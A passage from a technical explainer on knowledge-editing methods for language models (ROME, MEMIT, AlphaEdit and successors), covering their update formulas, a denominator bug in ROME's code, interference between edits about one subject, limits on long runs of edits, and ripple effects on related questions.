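| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
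| Constrained finetuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Every finetuning method got the edited prompt right, but ROME differed in doing well on both paraphrases and neighbours. In GPT-J, constrained finetuning left the neighbours almost as intact as ROME did but carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases. ROME's paraphrase score overstates how well its edits generalize, though, because its key matches exactly in any paraphrase that changes only the words after the name.

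The generated text supports the scores. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After constrained finetuning, the model called Curie a physicist or a medical man depending on how the prompt was worded. Volunteers who compared texts from the two methods were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with the inserted fact.

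Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and said they didn't intend it as a practical way to update large models. They also warned that an edited model fills in plausible new details with no basis in evidence, as in the vaccine example.

### Models that collapse after one edit

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that a few ROME edits each ruin the whole model, and they call these disabling edits. After a disabling edit, the model typically repeats a single word, fails at unrelated tasks, can't recall facts from earlier edits and no longer responds to new edits.

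Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in ROME's objective and found nothing there that would make some updates so large. The problem turned out to be in the released code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of ROME*, identified it independently. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but the code used it in only some places. Elsewhere it used the key for the subject with no opening text, written here as $k_o$:

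$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\;k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_o}$$

The denominator is always positive when the edit uses the same key throughout, because it is then a kind of squared length. If the edit uses two different keys, the denominator measures how well they match and can come close to zero.

In the two-entry example, suppose the key without an opening were $k_o = (0,\ 0.1)$. The denominator would be $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ instead of 1.25. The edited prompt would still work, because $k_o$ receives exactly the right value. But the unrelated key $(0, 1)$, which received 0.2 of the edit before, would now receive $0.25/0.025 = 10$ times the intended change, and the subject's averaged key would receive 50 times. A model with outputs of that size for most tokens can't produce sensible text.

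Yang and colleagues measured both parts of the fraction for known collapse cases and for 1,000 ordinary edits. In the two GPT models, the numerators differed between the groups by at most about a factor of two, and the denominators by a factor of more than 200. The table also gives the highest perplexity after an edit in each group. Perplexity is low when a model predicts ordinary text well.

| Measurement | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
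| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, collapse cases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity, unedited model | 68.77 | 49.04 | 33.18 |
| Perplexity, ordinary edits | 74.32 | 50.77 | 36.68 |
| Perplexity, collapse cases | 26,084.66 | 25,909.24 | 10,574.76 |
| Perplexity, collapse cases with one key throughout | 70.71 | 51.77 | 33.20 |

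The last row is strong evidence for the diagnosis. Using the same key in every position, with no other change, removed the collapse in all three models.

### Why the subject's position matters

Every edit used this mix of keys, but hardly any caused a collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the subjects whose edits caused a collapse were single-token words at the start of the prompt, so $k_o$ is the key of the first token in the text.

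First tokens have unusual keys. Yang and colleagues found the same anomaly in the first tokens of ordinary prompts that they hadn't edited, so editing doesn't cause it. When they put random text in front of the subjects from the collapse cases, the keys became normal. They suspect that the first token is different because, in a left-to-right model, it can take in information only from itself. Consistent with this, they found no anomaly in the encoder of T5-3B, which reads in both directions.

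Benz and colleagues checked the pattern in GPT-2 XL with three edits that earlier studies hadn't used. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, raised perplexity 50-fold, and the denominator and the size of the update were both three orders of magnitude outside their usual range. An edit that began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token, did no damage, and neither did one with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt. Three hand-picked cases are few, but they show that, at least here, an edit does this damage only if its subject is a single token and comes first in the prompt.

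Llama-2 avoids most of these collapses because its tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker before every prompt, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the same subjects caused collapse in Llama-2. A sentence that starts with "I" would carry the same risk in a model without such a marker. Edits to 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records still cause Llama-2 to collapse, but these cases follow a different pattern that nobody has explained.

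### What the corrected version repairs

Gupta and colleagues call the version that uses the averaged key in every position r-ROME. Yang and colleagues made the same correction and called it C-ROME. Gupta and colleagues also tested p-ROME, which uses the key without openings in every position. It avoids the mismatch too, because the denominator is again a squared length.

For 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the overall score was 89.32 with the original code, 92.22 with r-ROME and 91.42 with p-ROME. In GPT-2 XL, the correction did not raise the score, which was 89.35 before and 89.18 after. The change should be small because each edit starts from a fresh model, so a few ruined models barely affect the average. This probably helped the fault go unnoticed.

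The benefit is much clearer when edits accumulate in one model, where a single disabling edit damages all later results. After 5,000 edits in a row, GPT-J scored 57.53 with the original code and 80.20 with r-ROME. But r-ROME still degrades the model. Its specificity was 80.62% for separate edits and 59.52% at the end of the sequence. Gupta and colleagues report that the updates keep growing and that performance on other tasks declines at scale, which they regard as a limitation of ROME itself.

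Nor does the correction make the problem subjects editable. On the former collapse cases, Yang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 5.19% in GPT-2 XL, 30.59% in GPT-J and 18.65% in Llama-2, against more than 90% for ordinary edits. The leak formula accounts for this. The corrected edit attaches to the averaged key, and the share that reaches the subject at the start of a prompt is

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_o}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

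The correction moves the tiny number from the denominator to the numerator, so the edit, which used to be far too large, is now too small to reach its target.

Yang and colleagues propose adding random text in front of such prompts when using the model, too. This raised efficacy to 100% in both GPT models, but paraphrase success reached only 16.88% and 32.94%, compared with 41.88% and 50.00% for ordinary edits. It didn't help in Llama-2. It is also awkward, since users would have to know which subjects had been edited.

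### When a reworded prompt misses the key

Keys can also fail to match at later tokens. Any change to the name, or to the words before it, produces a different key, and the share formula determines how much of the edit still applies. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on the formula's numerator, $k_*^\top C^{-1}k'$, which it calls whitened similarity. An edit is robust if this similarity is high for every way of referring to the subject, and specific if it is low for everything else. The paper's exact thresholds come from a simplified network with a single attention layer between the edit and the prediction, so they are only a guide for real models.

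To see whether real keys meet these conditions, they took 100 CounterFact facts in Llama-2 7B and compared each subject's original key with its keys under three changes. They replaced the subject's name with another name supplied by GPT-4o mini, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to the prompt, or shuffled the name's tokens. They scaled the similarity so that the original key scores 1, which makes it the same quantity as the share. Renaming and shuffling generally brought the similarity below 0.4, sometimes down to the level of random keys. With the added text, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

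They then edited 400 facts one at a time with ROME and counted how often the new object was the model's top prediction, in percent:

| Prompt | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As edited | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Long unrelated text added | 89.8 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Subject renamed | 61.0 | 71.1 | 63.2 |
| Name's tokens shuffled | 13.0 | 14.6 | 20.0 |

The result for renamed subjects is the important one. A model that puts Slovenia in Antarctica but the Republic of Slovenia in Europe has learned about a string of tokens, not a country. Failures on shuffled names such as "ia Sloven" matter less, because those names no longer clearly refer to anything. Correcting the code makes no difference to the result for renamed subjects. With r-ROME, the corrected version, Llama-2 got 58.9% of them right.

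Prompts that keep the name do better. Sun and colleagues put the same subjects into different templates in Llama-3 8B and found that the vectors at the end of the name were very similar across templates. However, they measured this with cosine similarity, which ignores $C$ and can overstate how well the vectors match for the edit. In the two-entry example, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.71, but the share is 0.2.

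The choice of layer also affects how well an edit carries over to reworded prompts. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited 100 CounterFact facts at several layers of GPT-J. Paraphrase success was 99.5% at layer 5 and 73.0% at layer 20, while efficacy fell only from 100% to 94%. They also compared the subject's key in original and reworded prompts for 500 other facts and found that the keys differed more in later layers. This probably explains part of the drop in paraphrase success. However, an edit at layer 20 also leaves the model few layers in which to use the new value, and their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

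### Why a stronger edit doesn't help

ROME succeeds with 61% of renamed subjects even though most of their keys receive less than 0.4 of the edit, probably because the value is much stronger than it needs to be. Yan and colleagues found that ROME's values in Llama-2 have far larger norms than the outputs they replace. Benz and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL. When they applied the unembedding after each layer, "South" became the top prediction at layer 42 in the unedited model, while "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24 in the edited one. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model produces the inserted answer more directly than it produced the original.

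The edit adds to the old output without removing it, so a strong enough value can work even at a fraction of its strength. For example, 0.4 of the change may be enough to outweigh "Seattle".

An editor could therefore reach more rewordings by making the value stronger, but this would increase the change to every other key by the same factor. If a renamed subject and an unrelated subject both have a share of 0.3, any choice of value changes both equally. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. Michael Jordan's closest match was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and the BMW Z3's was one about a Toyota Celica. They report these matches as unscaled similarities, so the figures don't show what share of an edit each passage would receive. The pairs make sense, because a model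 presumably predicts text better if it treats two basketball players alike, but this makes it harder to edit only one of them.

As a remedy, Yan and colleagues train a small adapter that pulls the different keys for an edited subject towards $k_*$, with a gate meant to leave other tokens alone. In Llama-2, the adapter raised ROME's success from 61.0% to 88.0% for renamings seen in training and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones, so about a quarter of these still failed. Specificity fell from 96.1% to 94.6% in Llama-2 and from 95.6% to 91.0% in Qwen2. The adapter also needs its own training and stays in the model afterwards, so the method is much less simple than changing one matrix with one formula.

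## How mass editing writes many facts, and where they interfere

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT and used it to write 10,000 facts into one model. ROME requires one key to produce one value exactly, while MEMIT computes a change that fits thousands of new key-value pairs at once and allows a small error on each. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two methods.

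### From least squares to the MEMIT update

Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys for what the model already knows and the columns of $V_0$ the outputs that belong to them. Let $K$ hold the keys of the facts to be edited and $V$ their new values. The new matrix $W + \Delta$ should fit both sets, so MEMIT minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

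$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + VK^\top$$

As with ROME, the derivation assumes that $W$ was already the best fit for the old pairs, so that $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this leaves $\Delta(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top) = (V - WK)K^\top$. With $C$ for $K_0K_0^\top$ and $R$ for $V - WK$, the gap between the desired and current outputs, the update is

$$\Delta = RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

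Nobody has the full set of old keys, so Meng and colleagues again estimate the keys' covariance from a sample of text. They multiply this estimate by a weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves more of the old knowledge but writes the new facts less strongly.

For a single edit with key $k$, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$. If $s$ is 9, the edit makes 90% of the intended change to the output for $k$.

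With many edits, the keys also affect one another. Sun and colleagues rewrite the update in an equivalent form that makes this visible:

$$\Delta = R\,(I + G)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1}, \qquad G = K^\top C^{-1}K$$

Each off-diagonal entry of $G$ is the whitened similarity between the keys of two edited facts. If these entries are all zero, each edit has the same effect as it would alone. A batch can therefore hold thousands of facts about different subjects, as long as their keys are dissimilar enough.

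### Spreading the change over layers

MEMIT edits several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing suggested that the MLPs contribute to recall. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had linked smaller weight changes to more robust edits. This is possible because the residual stream sums the contributions of the six layers.

The procedure for GPT-J has three steps:

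1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector $z$ that makes the model produce the new object when it replaces the vector $h$ at the end of the subject's name after layer 8.
2. The software computes the keys at layer 3 and uses the formula to make that layer's MLP supply one sixth of the gap $z - h$, for all facts together.
3. It runs the changed model again, measures what remains of each gap, and assigns one fifth of it to layer 4, one quarter of the next remainder to layer 5, and so on until layer 8 has to supply everything that is left.

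If every layer supplied exactly its assigned amount, each would contribute a sixth of the total. When a layer falls short, the later ones make up part of the difference, but nothing corrects a shortfall at layer 8, the last one edited. The model has to run again after each step because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it.

### Ten thousand edits in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They compared it with finetuning, with MEND and with ROME applied to one fact after another. The table gives the results for 10,000 CounterFact edits. All scores are percentages except fluency, which drops when text becomes repetitive.

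| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Finetuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

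ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits, its scores were about what choosing at random between the old and new objects would give. The fault in its released code may have contributed, because the corrected version holds up much better in long runs of edits. MEMIT's overall score after 10,000 edits was 85.8. MEND left the model almost unchanged, which explains its high specificity.

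Editing GPT-J with MEMIT lowered specificity by nearly ten points. On zsRE, where the edits insert true answers and the control questions are unrelated to them, accuracy on the control questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. The model correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases.

For small batches, ROME generalised better to paraphrases, probably because it enforces the new value exactly. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

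### AlphaEdit and its projection

In MEMIT's objective, a large enough gain on the new facts can outweigh damage to the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this trade-off with a restriction on which changes are allowed. The goal is $\Delta K_0 = 0$, so that the edited matrix gives exactly its old output for every preserved key.

They find the directions that the preserved keys don't use by decomposing $K_0K_0^\top$ into eigenvectors. An eigenvalue near zero means that the sampled keys have almost no component in that direction. If the columns of $\hat{U}$ are the eigenvectors with such eigenvalues, then $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ is a projection that keeps only the unused directions, and $PK_0 \approx 0$. AlphaEdit considers only changes of the form $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$. The old keys no longer need a term in the objective, which becomes

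$$\|(W+\tilde{\Delta}P)K - V\|^2 + \|\tilde{\Delta}P\|^2$$

The second term keeps the change small. Setting the derivative to zero and using $PP = P$ gives

$$(\Delta K - R)K^\top P + \Delta = 0$$

$$\Delta = RK^\top P\,(KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

When edits arrive in several rounds, Fang and colleagues penalize changes to the layer's output on the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits, which adds the term $K_pK_p^\top P$ inside the bracket. They compute $P$ once per model, so using it adds little computation.

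The guarantee covers the keys in $K_0$ and any linear combination of them, however large the edit is. It is exact only if those keys have no component in the directions treated as unused. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, they treat every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused. Edits can therefore slightly change the output for preserved keys. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes the projection as approximate for this reason.

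A fact missing from the sample may have a key that lies partly in the free directions. For a single edit, another key $k'$ receives this share of the intended change:

$$\frac{k^\top P k'}{1 + k^\top P k}$$

Suppose keys have two entries and ordinary text uses only the second, so $P$ keeps only the first. An edit with key $(1, 1)$ then has no effect on $(0, 1)$, but the edited key and $(1, 0)$ each receive half of the intended change. An edit does nothing if the subject's key lies entirely in the protected directions, because $Pk$ is then zero.

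The projection also cannot protect other facts about an edited subject when they share the edited fact's key. Only the penalty protects earlier edits, so a later edit can still disturb them.

### What the 2026 reproduction confirmed

Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in rounds of 100. After the last round, efficacy on CounterFact in Llama-3 8B was 65.65% with MEMIT and 98.90% with AlphaEdit. The efficacy gain was much smaller in GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.55%, but AlphaEdit raised specificity from 63.64% to 75.48%.

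In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment with the released code. The table compares their CounterFact results with the originals.

| Model | Results | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | Original | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 | 32.40 |
| | Reproduced | 99.25 | 93.40 | 68.96 | 3.44 |
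| GPT-2 XL | Original | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 | 39.38 |
| | Reproduced | 99.50 | 94.60 | 66.05 | 2.57 |
| GPT-J | Original | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 | 42.08 |
| | Reproduced | 99.80 | 96.05 | 75.70 | 15.44 |

The probability-based scores match closely, as do the zsRE results. They also confirm that specificity falls substantially from 89.48% in unedited Llama-3, so the projection doesn't fully preserve the neighbouring facts in CounterFact.

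The scores for generated text were lower than the published values, far lower for consistency and 8 to 15% lower for fluency. Part of the problem is the released generation code, which appears to mishandle prompts of different lengths in the same batch. With this code, even the unedited Llama-3 scored only 3.55 on consistency, so the low score after editing is not enough by itself to show that editing ruined the text. When Suresh and Hariharan used a standard generation function instead, the unedited model's score moved towards the published value, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. They could not establish whether the edits or a remaining fault in the code caused this.

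Suresh and Hariharan also tried newer models. AlphaEdit worked in two small Llama-3.2 models and in Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy was 99.80% and specificity fell only slightly. In Gemma-2 2B, efficacy was 45.25%, and accuracy on the edited zsRE questions fell from 10.85% to 0.43%. They suspect the cause is Gemma-2's extra normalisation step after the MLP, which rescales the output that the edit was calculated to produce. AlphaEdit also failed in Phi-3, with an efficacy of 48.85%, but this result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already gave the false object the higher probability in 46.35% of records. It also assigned "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities, which may point to a fault in the test.

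### Two facts about one subject

Suppose an editor wants to change a model's stored facts so that the Space Needle is in Rome and has a different architect. The two facts are compatible, but the prompts for both edits begin with "The Space Needle", so the model computes the same key for both before it processes the relation.

The conflict is easiest to see with keys and values that are single numbers. Let both keys be 1, and let the required changes be $r_1$ and $r_2$. Then $RK^\top = r_1 + r_2$ and $KK^\top = 2$, so MEMIT's update is

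$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{C + 2}$$

Both prompts receive this same change, which is close to the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ when $C$ is small. With vectors, the prompt about the city gets about half of the change towards "Rome" and half of the change towards the new architect. For $n$ facts about one subject, each gets roughly $1/n$ of its own change, mixed with parts of all the others. The values that editors write are often stronger than necessary, so a fact may survive at half strength, but probably not at a tenth.

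AlphaEdit has the same problem, because equal keys remain equal after projection. With ROME, the second edit replaces the key's output with a new value, and the first fact survives only if that value happens to preserve it. A prompt that puts the relation first, such as "The architect of the Space Needle is", can produce a somewhat different key, but the standard templates mostly start with the subject. The same problem would arise if an editor used "I" as the subject of every statement a model makes about itself.

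CounterFact couldn't reveal the interference between facts about the same subject, because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) tested for it with two sets of 100 invented facts. Both sets had the same relations and objects, but one used a different subject for each fact and the other used John Smith for all of them. MEMIT's success rate hardly changed as the batch grew to 100 facts about different subjects, but with John Smith it dropped sharply at two facts and was below 50% at ten.

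As a repair, they group the facts about each subject and search for one value that makes the model produce all the right objects:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

Each key then needs to produce only one value. This can work if later layers can read different answers from the same vector depending on the relation, as in the mechanism that causal tracing suggested. The table shows efficacy, in percent, on batches of 100 facts.

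| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, John Smith | MEMIT-Merge, John Smith | Finetuning, John Smith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 | 52 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 | 28 |

Finetuning did about as well with facts about John Smith as with facts about different subjects, which supports the shared-key explanation. A further test on Qwen2.5-1.5B also supports it, because success fell as the keys in a batch got closer together on average. Merging helps a great deal, but the success rate of more than 90% that Dong and colleagues highlight is for smaller batches. With 100 facts about one person, which is an extreme case, a third or more of the edits fail in three of the four models, and only 32 to 44% of paraphrases succeed.

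### Later edits that undo earlier ones

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more realistic benchmark, S2RKE, which has 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects. Each subject has 3 to 13 facts, with an average of 4.9.

They compared edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. They tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT) did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Finetuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with.

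To test whether later edits cause the damage, Duan and colleagues made a series of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different subjects. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit shared its subject, including in GPT-J, where the cosine similarity between two keys for the same subject was close to 1.

The standard tests can miss this. In an earlier trial with MEMIT, Duan and colleagues raised the number of facts per subject from one to three while keeping the total number of edits the same. Efficacy and paraphrase success fell, but specificity and perplexity stayed the same, so an editor who checked only for damage to the rest of the model would find nothing wrong. They do not propose a fix.

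### Statements that work and questions that fail

Merging the values also leaves a weakness that tests with the original sentences don't reveal. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that after MEMIT-Merge edits, a model could complete the statements used for editing but often failed when asked for the same facts in a question or instruction.

They looked for the cause in 200 samples from S2RKE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. First, they measured how much random noise they could add to the edited value before accuracy on the original statements fell below 90%. An isolated edit tolerated noise of size 92.9 on average, but a merged value tolerated only 23.3, because one vector had to produce several answers. Second, they measured how far the edit's contribution to the output moved when a question or instruction replaced the statement. It moved 26.1 on average, slightly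 more than the merged value tolerated.

The keys hardly changed between forms of the prompt, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues attribute the movement to the covariance matrix $C$, whose inverse magnifies small differences in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4.

Comparing the two sizes only roughly predicts which prompts will fail, because the noise was random, whereas rewording a prompt moves the output in a particular direction, and because all the figures are averages. Liu and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but these measurements can't establish that.

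Their repair, RoSE, uses the identity matrix and computes each fact's value from several wordings of that fact, including different kinds of prompt. They tested it on 2,000 instruction-style queries held out from the editing data. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, efficacy | Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrases | Llama-3.1 8B, efficacy | Llama-3.1 8B, paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
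| Unedited | 26.0 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 44.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 87.3 | 66.9 |

RoSE did best in both models, and removing either of its two parts made it worse. But a third of the paraphrases still failed, and the unedited models already got about 40% right. Some of the improvement probably comes from more varied prompts, which would help other methods too.

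Liu and colleagues argue that $C$ is unnecessary because keys for different subjects are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 in their example. RoSE lowered scores on unrelated facts by at most one point, which supports their argument. It is less clear whether the argument would hold for closely related subjects, such as the two basketball players whose keys Yan and colleagues found to be similar.

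A second test, LoCoMo-Edit, uses facts about a character drawn from long conversations. RoSE raised the word-overlap score for answers (F1) from 11.3 to 21.9 in Qwen and from 9.4 to 24.5 in Llama. MEMIT-Merge reached 15.9 in Qwen and 14.4 in Llama. RoSE's scores are the best in the comparison but still low. RoSE also needs all the facts about a subject at once, so it can't add one new fact each week.

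Edits can fail when the prompt format changes even if they don't share a subject. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited zsRE facts in question form and then prompted for the same answers with unfinished sentences. About 70% of the edits that had worked in question form failed with the unfinished sentences.

### How many edits a model can take

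The same paper contains the best-known early study of long runs of edits. Gupta and colleagues took four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated within a sample, and applied them one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They repeatedly tested whether new edits had worked, whether earlier edits still held, and how well the models performed on four general language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection.

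At first, almost every new ROME edit succeeded, but specificity fell steadily, and the model slowly lost earlier edits and became worse at the general tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a disabling edit ruined the model. The fault in ROME's code probably explains many of these sudden failures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues report the same two phases for MEMIT, whose formula lacks the faulty denominator.

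*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested several methods and models on general benchmarks and concluded that the practical limit was even lower, at no more than a few dozen edits for most methods. The models had also become less safe by that point, even those trained to refuse harmful requests.

AlphaEdit raised the limit to thousands of edits but didn't remove it. Suresh and Hariharan continued their runs to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact, in percent.

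| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. GPT-J recovered after another 5,000, which is strange because more edits should not repair a damaged model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. On the general benchmarks, by contrast, most models declined gradually. Llama-3 8B lost the most. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

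*HoReN* (2026) separately reports a sudden drop in Llama-3.1 8B, where AlphaEdit's overall score fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.10 after 5,000. The paper attributes this to AlphaEdit's projection being fixed at the start and so unable to include the directions that later edits use.

Several newer methods address the causes of this damage. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that repeated edits overfit the new facts and make the edited matrix grow, so that its layer contributes too much to the model's output. Their method, ENCORE, stops the search for each value earlier and limits the growth. They report 10,000 sequential edits with no loss on general tasks. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports stable results on zsRE for up to 15,000 facts in Llama-3 8B. *BetaEdit* (2026)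 measures how the leak through AlphaEdit's projection builds up over 10,000 edits, and reduces that leak while keeping MMLU performance largely intact.

*UltraEdit* (2025) claims the most edits, 2 million, using a method that continually normalises its calculations as the model changes. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that it didn't test how the edited models perform at that scale. In *HoReN*'s comparison, UltraEdit's score declined slowly instead of collapsing, from 0.73 after 2,000 edits to 0.67 after 10,000, but its score for preserving unrelated facts was only 0.42 by then. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that with this kind of normalisation, early edits can even help later ones. In its tests, the second half of a sequence of edits went better when the first half had been applied before it.

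So the limit of a few dozen edits is out of date, at least for separate facts in models of this size. But long runs on CounterFact rarely edit the same subject twice, so success in them doesn't show that a method can handle five facts about one person.

HoReN avoids interference by storing each edit as a separate entry instead of writing the facts into a shared matrix, so adding an entry leaves the others unchanged. It retrieves the entry whose key matches the prompt. On zsRE, its scores for edited questions, paraphrases and unrelated facts were all above 0.89 after 50,000 edits to Llama-3.1 8B. However, the new facts are in an added memory, and the model's original weights still contain the old ones.

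## How far an edit carries to related questions

An edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Rome should also change its answers to many questions that the editor never used. Some of these only reword the original question, while others require the model to combine the new fact with something else it knows. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Kind of question | Prompt after the edit | Answer if the edit carries over |
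| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | "The Space Needle can be found in" | Rome |
| Another name or description | "The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is in" | Rome |
| Reversed statement | "A well-known tower in Rome is the" | Space Needle |
| Logical consequence | "The Space Needle is in the country of" | Italy |
| Chain of two facts | "The mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands is" | The mayor of Rome |
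| Concept and instance | "A crocodile is a kind of", after an edit that redefines reptiles as musical instruments | Musical instrument |

The standard paraphrase score covers only the first row. How well a ROME or MEMIT edit carries over depends heavily on whether the prompt contains the edited name. If it does, the key roughly matches and the edit applies, but the model may then answer "Rome" when the right answer is "Italy". If the name is missing, the key usually doesn't match and the edit has little effect.

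### Why an edit runs in one direction

Suppose the edited model has to complete "Seattle's landmark is the". The subject of this prompt is Seattle, which has a different key from the Space Needle, so only a small share of the edit is likely to reach it. That share pushes the model towards "Rome" and does nothing specific to make "Space Needle" less likely. The matching key appears only after the model has written "Space Needle", which is the old answer.

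An early investigation of ROME by Thibodeau (2022), cited by He and colleagues, found that edits often fail to carry over to the reversed statement or to synonyms.

An editor can add a second edit about Seattle's landmark and a third about Rome's. But Rome has many landmarks, and an edit attached to "Rome" affects every question about the city and causes the same damage to other facts about the subject that Liu and colleagues measured. These edits also would not cover a prompt about the tower near Pike Place Market.

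Ordinary training has a similar weakness, known as the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to add knowledge to models, lists an editing method called BIRD that models a relation together with its inverse to reduce the problem.

### RippleEdits

The best-known test of ripple effects comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines an edit's severity as the number of facts that a model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Moving Rome to France would be severe, because it would change the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer facts.

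The RippleEdits benchmark covers facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. It has six criteria, illustrated with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
| --- | --- |
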